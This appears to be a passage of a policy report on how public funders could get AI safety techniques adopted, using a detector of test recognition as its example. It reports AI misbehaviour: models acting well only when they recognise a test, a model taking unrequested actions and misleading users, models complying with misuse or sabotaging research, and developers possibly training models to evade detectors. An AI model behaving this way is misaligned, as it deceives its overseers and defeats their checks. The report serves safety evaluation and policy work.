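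The worry about paperwork is justified for laws that require only documents. Early US air pollution laws, which had weak enforcement and no national standards, led to almost no inventions. Still, documents could help a regulator decide what to require next. Anthropic's own reports, for example, disclosed errors in its training and monitoring that outsiders would not otherwise have known about.

Large companies will try to shape the rules. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on June 2, 2026, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Developers know things about their models that Congress needs to know, so OpenAI's involvement doesn't prove that the proposal is bad. But rules can also be written to protect particular interests. According to Popp, Congress wrote its 1977 scrubber requirement partly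 to protect miners of high-sulphur coal, and this left plants less free to choose a cheaper way of cutting pollution. In the vaccine case, Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may lobby for product specifications that fit their own approach and exclude a rival's. An AI test that only a company with thousands of engineers can pass would likewise exclude smaller rivals.

Critics also say that developers will move to places with weaker rules. Utilities couldn't move their power plants abroad, but they avoided the 1979 standard by keeping old plants running, since it applied only to new and heavily modified ones. A developer might similarly keep a model just below the threshold at which a law applies, or release it later in Europe than elsewhere.

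The European law covers any company that offers its model in the EU, so a developer that moved its offices would still be bound by it unless it gave up its European customers. Another study by Popp, of equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from smoke, found that inventors responded to their own country's rules and not to foreign ones. AI differs because the EU's rules directly bind American developers that offer models there, while a German pollution limit didn't bind American power plants. Popp also found that American inventors later built on patents from countries that had regulated earlier, so even a developer that stayed out of Europe might eventually use a technique developed in response to European rules.

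## The view that open publication and free tools are enough

A developer can download a free safety tool and start using it the same day, without waiting for a law, a purchase contract or a start-up's sales team. Supporters of open release therefore want public funders to pay for good techniques and give them away. They argue that publishing working code accomplishes most of what ARPA-E needs investors and manufacturers to do.

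### The case for giving techniques away

A safety technique is mostly information, so supplying it to another user costs almost nothing, but charging for it keeps some users out. Suppose a patent stops developers from copying a monitor that detects when an agent exceeds its permissions. Three large developers would each pay $4 million for it, and two smaller ones would each pay $1 million. The owner would earn $12 million by charging $4 million, but only $5 million by charging the $1 million that all five would pay. It therefore charges $4 million, and the two smaller developers release their agents without the monitor. If one of those agents then wipes a hospital's records, patients are harmed because of a price that benefited only the owner.

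Free tools also make results easier to compare. If every developer measures deception with its own private test, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects an honest model or an easy test. When the UK's AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI) released a free testing framework called Inspect in 2024, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that collaboration on testing required "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations", according to UKAuthority.

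### Who uses Inspect and Petri

Inspect lets researchers write multi-step tests, run them on models from different companies, score the results and log everything each model did. More than 240 people have contributed to its code since May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. METR has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect. After a three-month trial, Apollo Research retired its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect.

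Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists disadvantages of the switch, including less control over the design, a poorer fit with Apollo's needs and a longer wait for new features. Apollo still switched because Inspect had secure sandboxes and other features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

Developers and governments have used Inspect too. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists it as part of the setup for one developer's hacking tests. Inspect also has a companion library of ready-made tests, called Inspect Evals. A UK AISI researcher said that CAISI, the American testing centre, had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on a copy in that library.

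Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher writes a short scenario, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model being tested, playing the user and simulating the tools. A third model then reads the conversation and scores the tested model's behavior. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 111 scenarios. Anthropic has since used Petri on every new Claude model, and UK AISI made it a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

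In January 2026, Anthropic published Petri results in which it singled out Grok 4, a model from its competitor xAI, for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misleading users about them. Three months later, xAI audited its next model with an internal tool built on Petri, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI probably would not have paid Anthropic for the same test.

### Whether free tools affect releases

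The xAI case is better evidence of use than downloads or citations, because the company ran the test on a named model and published the results when it released the model. In the sabotage scenarios, Grok 4.20 acted against its user 14 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent for Grok 4. But when the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, it complied 32 per cent of the time, twice as often as Grok 4.

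xAI released the model anyway. Its card gives no audit score that would have delayed the release, and Anthropic's account of Petri doesn't describe a release that the tool held up. Both companies have therefore adopted Petri for measuring their models, but there is no public sign that either has made it part of a release rule.

A company can also stop using a free tool at any time. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) includes sections on dishonesty and sycophancy but no separate alignment audit. xAI may have run one without giving it a section, and a customer with a contract could ask whether it did.

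The use of interpretability tools is even harder to trace. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, helps researchers break the activity inside the company's open Gemma models into simpler parts. Free libraries such as TransformerLens and SAELens support similar work on other open models. A frontier developer could adapt any of these tools for its own models without telling anyone, so public download counts mainly measure interest among researchers.

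### Who pays for upkeep

Inspect has lasted partly because UK AISI paid staff to develop it and relies on it for its own evaluations. Inspect Evals has had more difficulty, even though many of the same organisations use it.

UK AISI began paying Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, to maintain the library in January 2025. By September the library had more than 90 tests, and Arcadia asked for funding for the equivalent of 3 full-time staff instead of 1.5. Because of budget limits and a new requirement to include VAT, Arcadia got enough for 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer bug reports and review new code promptly.

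The work is tedious but necessary. When a widely used Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0, some tests stopped working. Other changes can be worse because a test still runs but gives different results, and nobody notices.

Donors on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, provided $50,000 to fill the gap. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo and so had seen the benefits. He thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. With the donations, Arcadia had £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year at that rate. The average grant from UK AISI's Alignment Project is about £450,000, so maintaining the whole library for a year would cost less than the average new research project.

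The donations didn't solve the problem for long. By May 2026 the library had more than 120 tests, and its maintainers stopped accepting code for new ones. Keeping so many tests reliable and compatible in one package "was not sustainable", according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Authors now keep each new test in their own online repository, and the library links to it. This prevents one test from breaking another, but a doctoral student who writes a test may stop repairing it after graduating.

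The library's existing tests still run, and Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains them. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) came out on November 23, though the maintainers now accept code changes only from people they approved in advance.

Petri has moved to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also works on Inspect. Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI company so that others would trust its results, but it didn't say in the announcement who would pay for future work. Some of the people who write this software have very little financial security. One programmer, whose code Meridian had built two of its packages on, was asking donors on Manifund to fund another month of work.

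Companies that need a free tool can pool their money to support it. ROOST, a non-profit that develops free software for finding child abuse images and other harmful material online, started in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years. That is almost $7 million a year, many times what Inspect Evals had. Its backers included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. In October 2025 OpenAI worked with ROOST to release open-weight models that can check content against a platform's own written rules. Frontier developers could easily fund a shared library of safety tests in the same way, although each would still be tempted to let the others pay.

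### Why a paper is often not enough

In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term *absorptive capacity* for a firm's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful knowledge from outside. They argued that a firm builds this ability largely by doing related research itself. A firm that has never worked on batteries will struggle to judge a paper about a new electrolyte, even if the paper is free.

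Frontier developers have plenty of absorptive capacity for AI safety research, but a hospital may have almost none. The hospital can download Inspect for free, but it needs someone to write a test that resembles its appointment system and read the logs. It also needs a secure place to run the agent, and Irregular's tests showed that a mistake there can have serious consequences. UK AISI says most teams build this infrastructure from scratch. It has published a guide to its own, which should help a team that already has engineers.

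Even specialists find that papers leave out details. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the Inspect Evals team rebuilt published tests and checked whether its results came within 5 per cent of the originals. Larger differences were fairly common, because authors often didn't publish their exact settings and some of the original code had bugs. To save money, contributors often checked a new version on only 10 to 20 per cent of the questions, or on as many as $100 would pay for, so they could miss rare errors.

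The Inspect Evals team dealt with this partly by training people. With money from Open Philanthropy, it ran five-week courses in which one manager supervised five to ten volunteers as they rebuilt tests. Know-how also spreads when people change jobs. Arcadia hired a technical lead who had spent 20 months at UK AISI, and one of its engineers was splitting his time between the library and a contract with Anthropic. He could probably explain in an hour what someone would need days to work out from the code.

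### From small models to frontier ones

University teams usually test their methods on small open models, because they can't afford to train a frontier model and can't see the weights of one. Some failures hardly appear in small models. For example, a model must be able to recognise a test before it can behave well just for the test.

The training methods that Anthropic's automated researchers recently found on a small model also worked on somewhat larger ones. That is encouraging for anyone who publishes such a method, but frontier models are probably much larger still, and they go through far more reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting also did well on small models but seems to be only partly effective on frontier models.

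Tests can also fail to carry over, because many capable models recognise them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the scenarios and added a program that makes the auditor revise any message that looks unrealistic. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested fell by a median of 47 per cent. Even with these changes, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested notably more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

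Anthropic's changes made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and as a side effect, some models missed them. A researcher who looked only at the scores might have concluded that those models had become better behaved. Somebody had to read the conversations to find the real reason, and this will have to be done again for the next generation of models.

The third version of Petri can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in a real product. An outsider often can't get these without the developer's help, so although the tool is free to everyone, the developer can run a more realistic test with it than a university can.

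### When publication might do harm

Some safety techniques also make models more useful, and critics worry that publishing them speeds up AI development. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in 2023 that it had only a modest effect on the pace of AI, since others would soon have used something similar.

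The Stanford optimiser could raise the same problem. If developers can predict how a training run will turn out, they will waste less money on failed runs and can train more models. But that saving is also the best reason to expect developers to adopt the optimiser without a subsidy or a law. A funder that refused to publish anything with commercial value could publish only the techniques developers have least reason to use. The critics' worry seems most serious when a technique makes models much more capable and only slightly safer.

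Publishing a test can ruin it, since a model trained on the questions may score well only because it has seen the answers. Inspect Evals' head of technology, who posts as Jay, suggests that authors ask whether they would mind if frontier companies trained on their test. They might well mind if it covers advanced mathematics, where the score is supposed to measure a capability, but they might be pleased if it covers moral reasoning under uncertainty.

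One answer is to publish the software and keep the questions secret. Anyone could then inspect how the test works, and a developer couldn't train on the answers. However, Abbas and colleagues found no standard way for outsiders to run private tests without risking a leak, and proposed a trusted central system. A government institute would be a natural place to keep the questions, but it would have to pay people to write new ones as old ones leaked.

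### ARPA-E's free grid models

ARPA-E has funded free information too. The details of real electricity networks are confidential for security reasons, so researchers used to have few realistic networks to test new software on. ARPA-E's GRID DATA program, which began in 2016, paid teams to create artificial networks that behave much like real ones but don't reveal where any actual line or substation is. Engineers at Texas A&M University made one with 2,000 connection points that covers most of Texas. After the state's blackout in February 2021, researchers built on it to study which measures might have kept more power on.

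Nobody had to invest in Texas A&M to do this, so ARPA-E's count of private follow-on funding would not include it. A better measure would be how many grid operators and researchers used the networks, and whether anyone ran a real grid differently as a result. The second is as hard to find out as whether a Petri score has ever delayed a model's release.

ARPA-E also began using this kind of data itself when it ran a competition in which teams wrote software to operate artificial networks more cheaply and reliably. UK AISI likewise uses its own free tool, Inspect. A funder that does this will notice when the tool breaks and has a reason to pay for the repair.

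AI tests need that kind of funder more than grid models do because they go out of date faster. Power networks change slowly, so an artificial model of the Texas grid from several years ago still behaves much like a real grid. Anthropic had to rework Petri less than four months after releasing it.

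## Where the four views part and what evidence would decide

The four views differ mostly on questions of fact: whether developers adopt outside techniques voluntarily, whether outsiders can finish a technique without a frontier model, whether customers pay for the kinds of safety that matter most, and whether a regulator can describe good practice without locking in today's methods. To compare these disagreements, suppose a public funder pays a university team £600,000 over 18 months for a program that detects when a model has recognised that it is in a test.

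### The invented detector

Testers would want this program because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026), a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may also take harmful actions that it would avoid in real life. In that investigation, most models raised the possibility in a majority of runs that the internet services they reached were simulated.

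Reading a model's reasoning is the simplest way to find out what it suspects, but it can miss a lot. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the *activations* of six open-weight models, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, v. A new prompt with activations a scores a·v/|v|, which measures how far its activations lie in that direction.

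With the best layer of each model, this score ranked a random test prompt and a random real one in the right order more than 70 per cent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's written answers showed no sign that the model suspected a test, and the few signs that appeared had little relation to the scores. The university team would try to build a more accurate detector of the same kind.

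### Whether developers adopt outside techniques voluntarily

The case for leaving adoption to developers depends on their using safety techniques voluntarily. So does the case for open release, since a free tool has no effect until someone uses it. The case for regulation depends on developers not adopting the techniques voluntarily, at least those that mainly protect outsiders. Start-ups are viable in either case if somebody pays them.

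Some of the best evidence comes from research on test recognition. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic gave UK AISI an early version to test for sabotage of safety research. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), UK AISI used new methods for making tests more realistic, which it had developed with Anthropic and outside collaborators. These are probably the methods in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), whose authors include staff of both organisations. In one method, a simulator drafts several versions of each step, revises them with advice from a copy of the tested model, and uses the most realistic one. The other runs the model inside software that imitates a real coding product.

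A public institute helped develop techniques that testers have used on at least two frontier models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic co-developed them, as it did inoculation prompting, and they test models without changing how developers train them. Law may also have contributed to their use, since Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's AI law and the EU's Code of Practice.

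The evidence suggests that developers will voluntarily adopt cheap techniques that their own staff helped to create, but there is little evidence on whether they will adopt expensive training methods invented entirely elsewhere. If a developer announced that it had trained a named model with the Stanford optimiser and accepted 5 per cent higher costs, the case for relying on developers would be much stronger. If several such methods worked on large open models and no developer had reported trying them two years later, supporters of regulation would have the better argument.

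### Whether outsiders can finish a technique

Open release works best if a university team can finish a technique without a developer's help. The other three views depend less on this, because a developer can finish the work itself, a law can require access, and a start-up can negotiate access with each customer.

Outsiders can already finish techniques that only involve asking a model questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that asks a model whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. It works with any test written for Inspect. Across 12 models, the chance that a model rated a random test conversation as more likely to be a test than a random real one ranged from 76 to 89 per cent. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than guessing on another, so the researchers chose new ones for each model, which anyone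 who can pay to query the model can also do.

This tool measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, while the invented detector has to pick up recognition that happens unprompted. The detector needs the model's activations, which outsiders can't see in closed frontier models. Anthropic can see them, and its system card for Opus 4.6 has a section on suppressing the model's internal signals of test recognition, an experiment a university team could not have run. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage reporting that this led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions.

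Outsiders also lack records of real conversations to compare with their test results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models showed signs of recognizing a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in ordinary use, and at most 2.6 times as often in simulated deployments. Measuring these differences required records of ordinary use.

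As a partial substitute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used records of UK AISI's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The researchers could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, so even a government institute gets different access from different developers. A university may get much less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed a programme in which Anthropic gave outside safety researchers $1,000 of free use, and sometimes more.

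Developers have reason to be careful about giving access to activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that such access allows the most accurate testing but could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce that risk by having testers work on site or through a connection that keeps the model on the developer's servers. Either arrangement would suit the detector, because the team needs scores, not a copy of the model.

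For now, outsiders can finish developing techniques that work by asking a model questions, but they can only begin developing those that depend on a frontier model's activations. If a developer ran a detector built on open models on a frontier model, and it worked without modification, lack of access would be a much smaller obstacle than it seems today.

### Whether customers pay for what matters most

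Investors in safety start-ups need customers to spend roughly where the serious risks are. Supporters of regulation think they won't, and the products that AIUC and Promptfoo sell to businesses mostly support that view. Anthropic's recent testing fits the same pattern, though two examples could easily be a coincidence. Anthropic used a benchmark from the company Gray Swan to test Mythos 5 against prompt injection, a problem for any business with an AI agent. The taxpayer-funded UK AISI tested whether the model would sabotage safety research.

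The detector is also awkward to sell, because its findings are mostly bad news for the buyer. A developer whose model has just passed its safety tests would be paying to learn that the results might mean very little.

Some organisations might still pay for a detector. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often. An evaluator in that position would have a good reason to buy one. OpenAI might too. In September it added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on test recognition. But a handful of evaluators and developers would still be too few buyers to avoid the problem described earlier.

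Several testing companies could settle much of this disagreement by publishing their revenue by type of test and type of customer. If banks and hospitals paid for a substantial share of the tests that check whether a model deceives or recognizes that it is being tested, start-ups could probably sell such tests commercially. If three or four developers supplied nearly all of that revenue, start-ups would be useful contractors, but somebody else would have to create wider demand.

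### Whether a rule can keep up with the models

The case for regulation depends on someone specifying what developers must achieve, and the Opus 5 results show how easily a numerical limit can mislead. Suppose a law said that a model may mention the possibility of a test in no more than 10 per cent of runs. Opus 5 would have passed in UK AISI's main test, with 9.8 per cent. But when UK AISI showed it a real conversation next to an artificial copy and asked which was the test, it answered correctly 95 per cent of the time. A developer could also satisfy the law by training its model not to mention that it might be in a test, which would leave testers worse off.

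Any fixed number would also soon be out of date. On the same comparison, Opus 4.7 was right 72 per cent of the time, and UK AISI had raised every model's result by finding better ways to ask. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 talked about being tested significantly more than earlier models. Opus 5 then did so less, and Anthropic said it was unclear why.

A rule could instead set a result the detector must achieve and let developers choose the method. But nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test, so there are no definitive answers to score a detector against. An auditor could approximate them by taking 200 realistic conversations and adding a file that reveals the test to half of them. A detector would pass if it flagged at least 90 of those 100 conversations and no more than five of the others. The auditor would have to write new files each year and disguise them well, or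 developers might build detectors that spot the file and ignore the model's reaction to it.

A contract or an audit rule could probably specify a detector's accuracy in this way. It is much less clear what level of test recognition should stop a release. A trial would help decide whether a written standard is ready for use in law. Two evaluators would independently apply it to the same model, then to that model's successor. If they disagreed, it would be too early to write the standard into law.

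### The detector on each of the four routes

The early research is cheap. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied similar detectors using one small open model and a single chip. She also found the technical failure that most threatens the project. A detector trained in the usual way had learned to recognise the format of exams, so it labelled 94.5 per cent of ordinary requests as tests when she rewrote them as exam questions. The error fell to 7.2 per cent for a second detector, which she trained on tests and ordinary requests in both formats, though its task was easier because it had already seen examples of each kind.

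Suppose the team avoids this mistake and has a detector that works on open models. All the figures in the table are invented, and each extra cost comes on top of the £600,000 grant.

| Route | Extra cost | Access needed | First user | Likeliest failure | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers adopt it | £200,000 of the developer's own staff time and computing | Activations, which its staff already have | The team that audits models before release | The developer tries it once and tells nobody the result | It reports the detector's results for a named model and what it changed because of them |
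| A start-up sells it | £3 million from investors | Activations, under a contract with each developer | A commercial evaluator | The company turns to easier products for businesses | Two rival developers renew their contracts |
| A rule requires it | £1 million a year for a public tester | Activations, guaranteed by law | The public tester | Developers train models to hide what the detector looks for | A poor result forces a developer to repeat its safety tests |
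| The team gives it away | £150,000 a year for upkeep | Open models, then one trial on a frontier model | UK AISI or another Inspect user | It doesn't work on the next frontier model | Strangers get the same result without the team's help |

The start-up would probably fail because its market is too small. If five developers each paid £500,000 a year, it would earn £2.5 million. Even if it sold for ten times its revenue, or £25 million, investors who had paid £3 million for a fifth of it would get £5 million back. That is too little for a venture fund, so the fund's managers would push the company to find thousands of business customers, most of whom don't need to know whether a model has recognised a test.

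Leaving the detector to developers is the cheapest option for the public, though it may also be the one that teaches the public the least. The legal route costs more each year than the original grant, mainly because someone has to keep writing tests that no developer has seen.

### Which routes combine and which conflict

Open release and an audit duty work well together, because the duty gives companies a reason to use a detector and a free detector keeps the cost of compliance down. The team publishes its detector, and the law requires every developer to show that some detector meets the required result on its latest model. A small developer can use the free one, a large one can build a better one, and a start-up can sell help to anyone who wants it.

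Something similar has already happened without a law. Anthropic released Petri, and UK AISI built a version that Sonnet 4.5 judged less test-like than the original 74 per cent of the time. Anthropic later included UK AISI's findings on Opus 5 in the model's system card. The main change under an audit duty would be that a developer couldn't drop out after an embarrassing result.

The conflicts need to be settled before the grant begins. If a start-up insists on an exclusive licence, the team can't also give the detector away. A public funder could require the basic code to be released for free and let the company charge for support and for versions adapted to each model.

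Publishing the whole detector could also weaken it. A developer might reward a model, deliberately or by accident, for actions that keep the detector's score low, and the model could learn to recognise tests in a way the detector misses. Published tests already need repeated checking. For example, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web-search test, by about a quarter of a percentage point after finding more unintended solutions. The team could publish its code while an auditor keeps some test conversations and a second detector secret.

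Legal power may also conflict with voluntary access. Developers choose to give UK AISI early access to their models, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that they can stop at any time. If a bad result could block a release, they would have less reason to provide that access. A government that requires audits should therefore guarantee the auditor's access in the same law.

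### What a funder could record instead of private investment

ARPA-E's total for follow-on investment counts money whether or not anybody uses the technology. Public funders of AI safety could record adoption directly, and people have proposed versions of this for about twenty years. Many of the proposals come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Best Practices* advised the Pentagon to make more use of agreements about handing technology over, staff to manage relations between researchers and users, and measures of progress.

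The US Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels* describes a different tool, which scores a technology from 1 to 9 based on 17 risks to its adoption, such as supply chains and regulation. ARPA-E has its own Commercial Readiness Level scale. Such scores could help a funder plan, but they estimate readiness and don't record whether anyone adopted the technology. To track adoption, a funder could collect four facts about each project.

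The first is a named adopter before the award. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) offers some evidence that this matters. It studied ten randomly chosen DARPA programmes and found that military or commercial demand was one of the two most important factors in getting a technology into use, and that this demand was usually evident when the programme started. A team could game this measure with a polite letter from a friend at a developer, so the funder should ask the adopter what result would persuade it to use the technique and how many days of staff time it will spend on a trial. Very early work, such as the Stanford optimiser, might need an exemption.

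Use in a release decision is harder to fake, provided that the detector's result can change the decision. OpenAI says it introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. A developer could add the detector to such a process and agree to repeat the evaluation with more realistic tests if the detector flagged more than a fifth of the test runs. A developer that only wanted credit could instead list the detector among twenty pieces of evidence and ignore it. The funder should therefore count only cases in which the developer wrote down the limit and the consequence before running the test.

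The funder could also pay for independent replication on a current model, perhaps one released in the previous six months. An old result isn't enough, because Li and colleagues found that questions don't carry over between models. The inventors might choose a friendly laboratory and the model on which their method works best, so the funder should choose both.

The last fact is whether anyone still uses the technique after two further generations of models. An earlier GAO review found that Pentagon programmes for handing over new technology reported an average success rate of over 70 per cent. But about a quarter of the projects had gone to other organisations, such as test centres, for further development, and most programmes stopped tracking projects after the handover. GAO wanted the Pentagon to track the longer-term benefits, which it declined to require because following hundreds of projects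 would take too much work. UK AISI's Alignment Project has 60 projects, which one member of staff could probably follow with a few calls a year. Developers might answer more openly if the funder promised to publish only totals.

A developer could game this measure by counting two minor updates as generations, or by running the detector without reading its results. A funder should therefore define "generation" and "use" before it makes the first award. DARPA's definitions were so inconsistent that GAO could not reliably report how many of 150 completed programmes had succeeded in getting their technology used. One project carried the label "follow-on development" even though its funding had ended, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015). The funder should also ask why any developer stopped using the detector, because a detector dropped for a better one should still count as a success.
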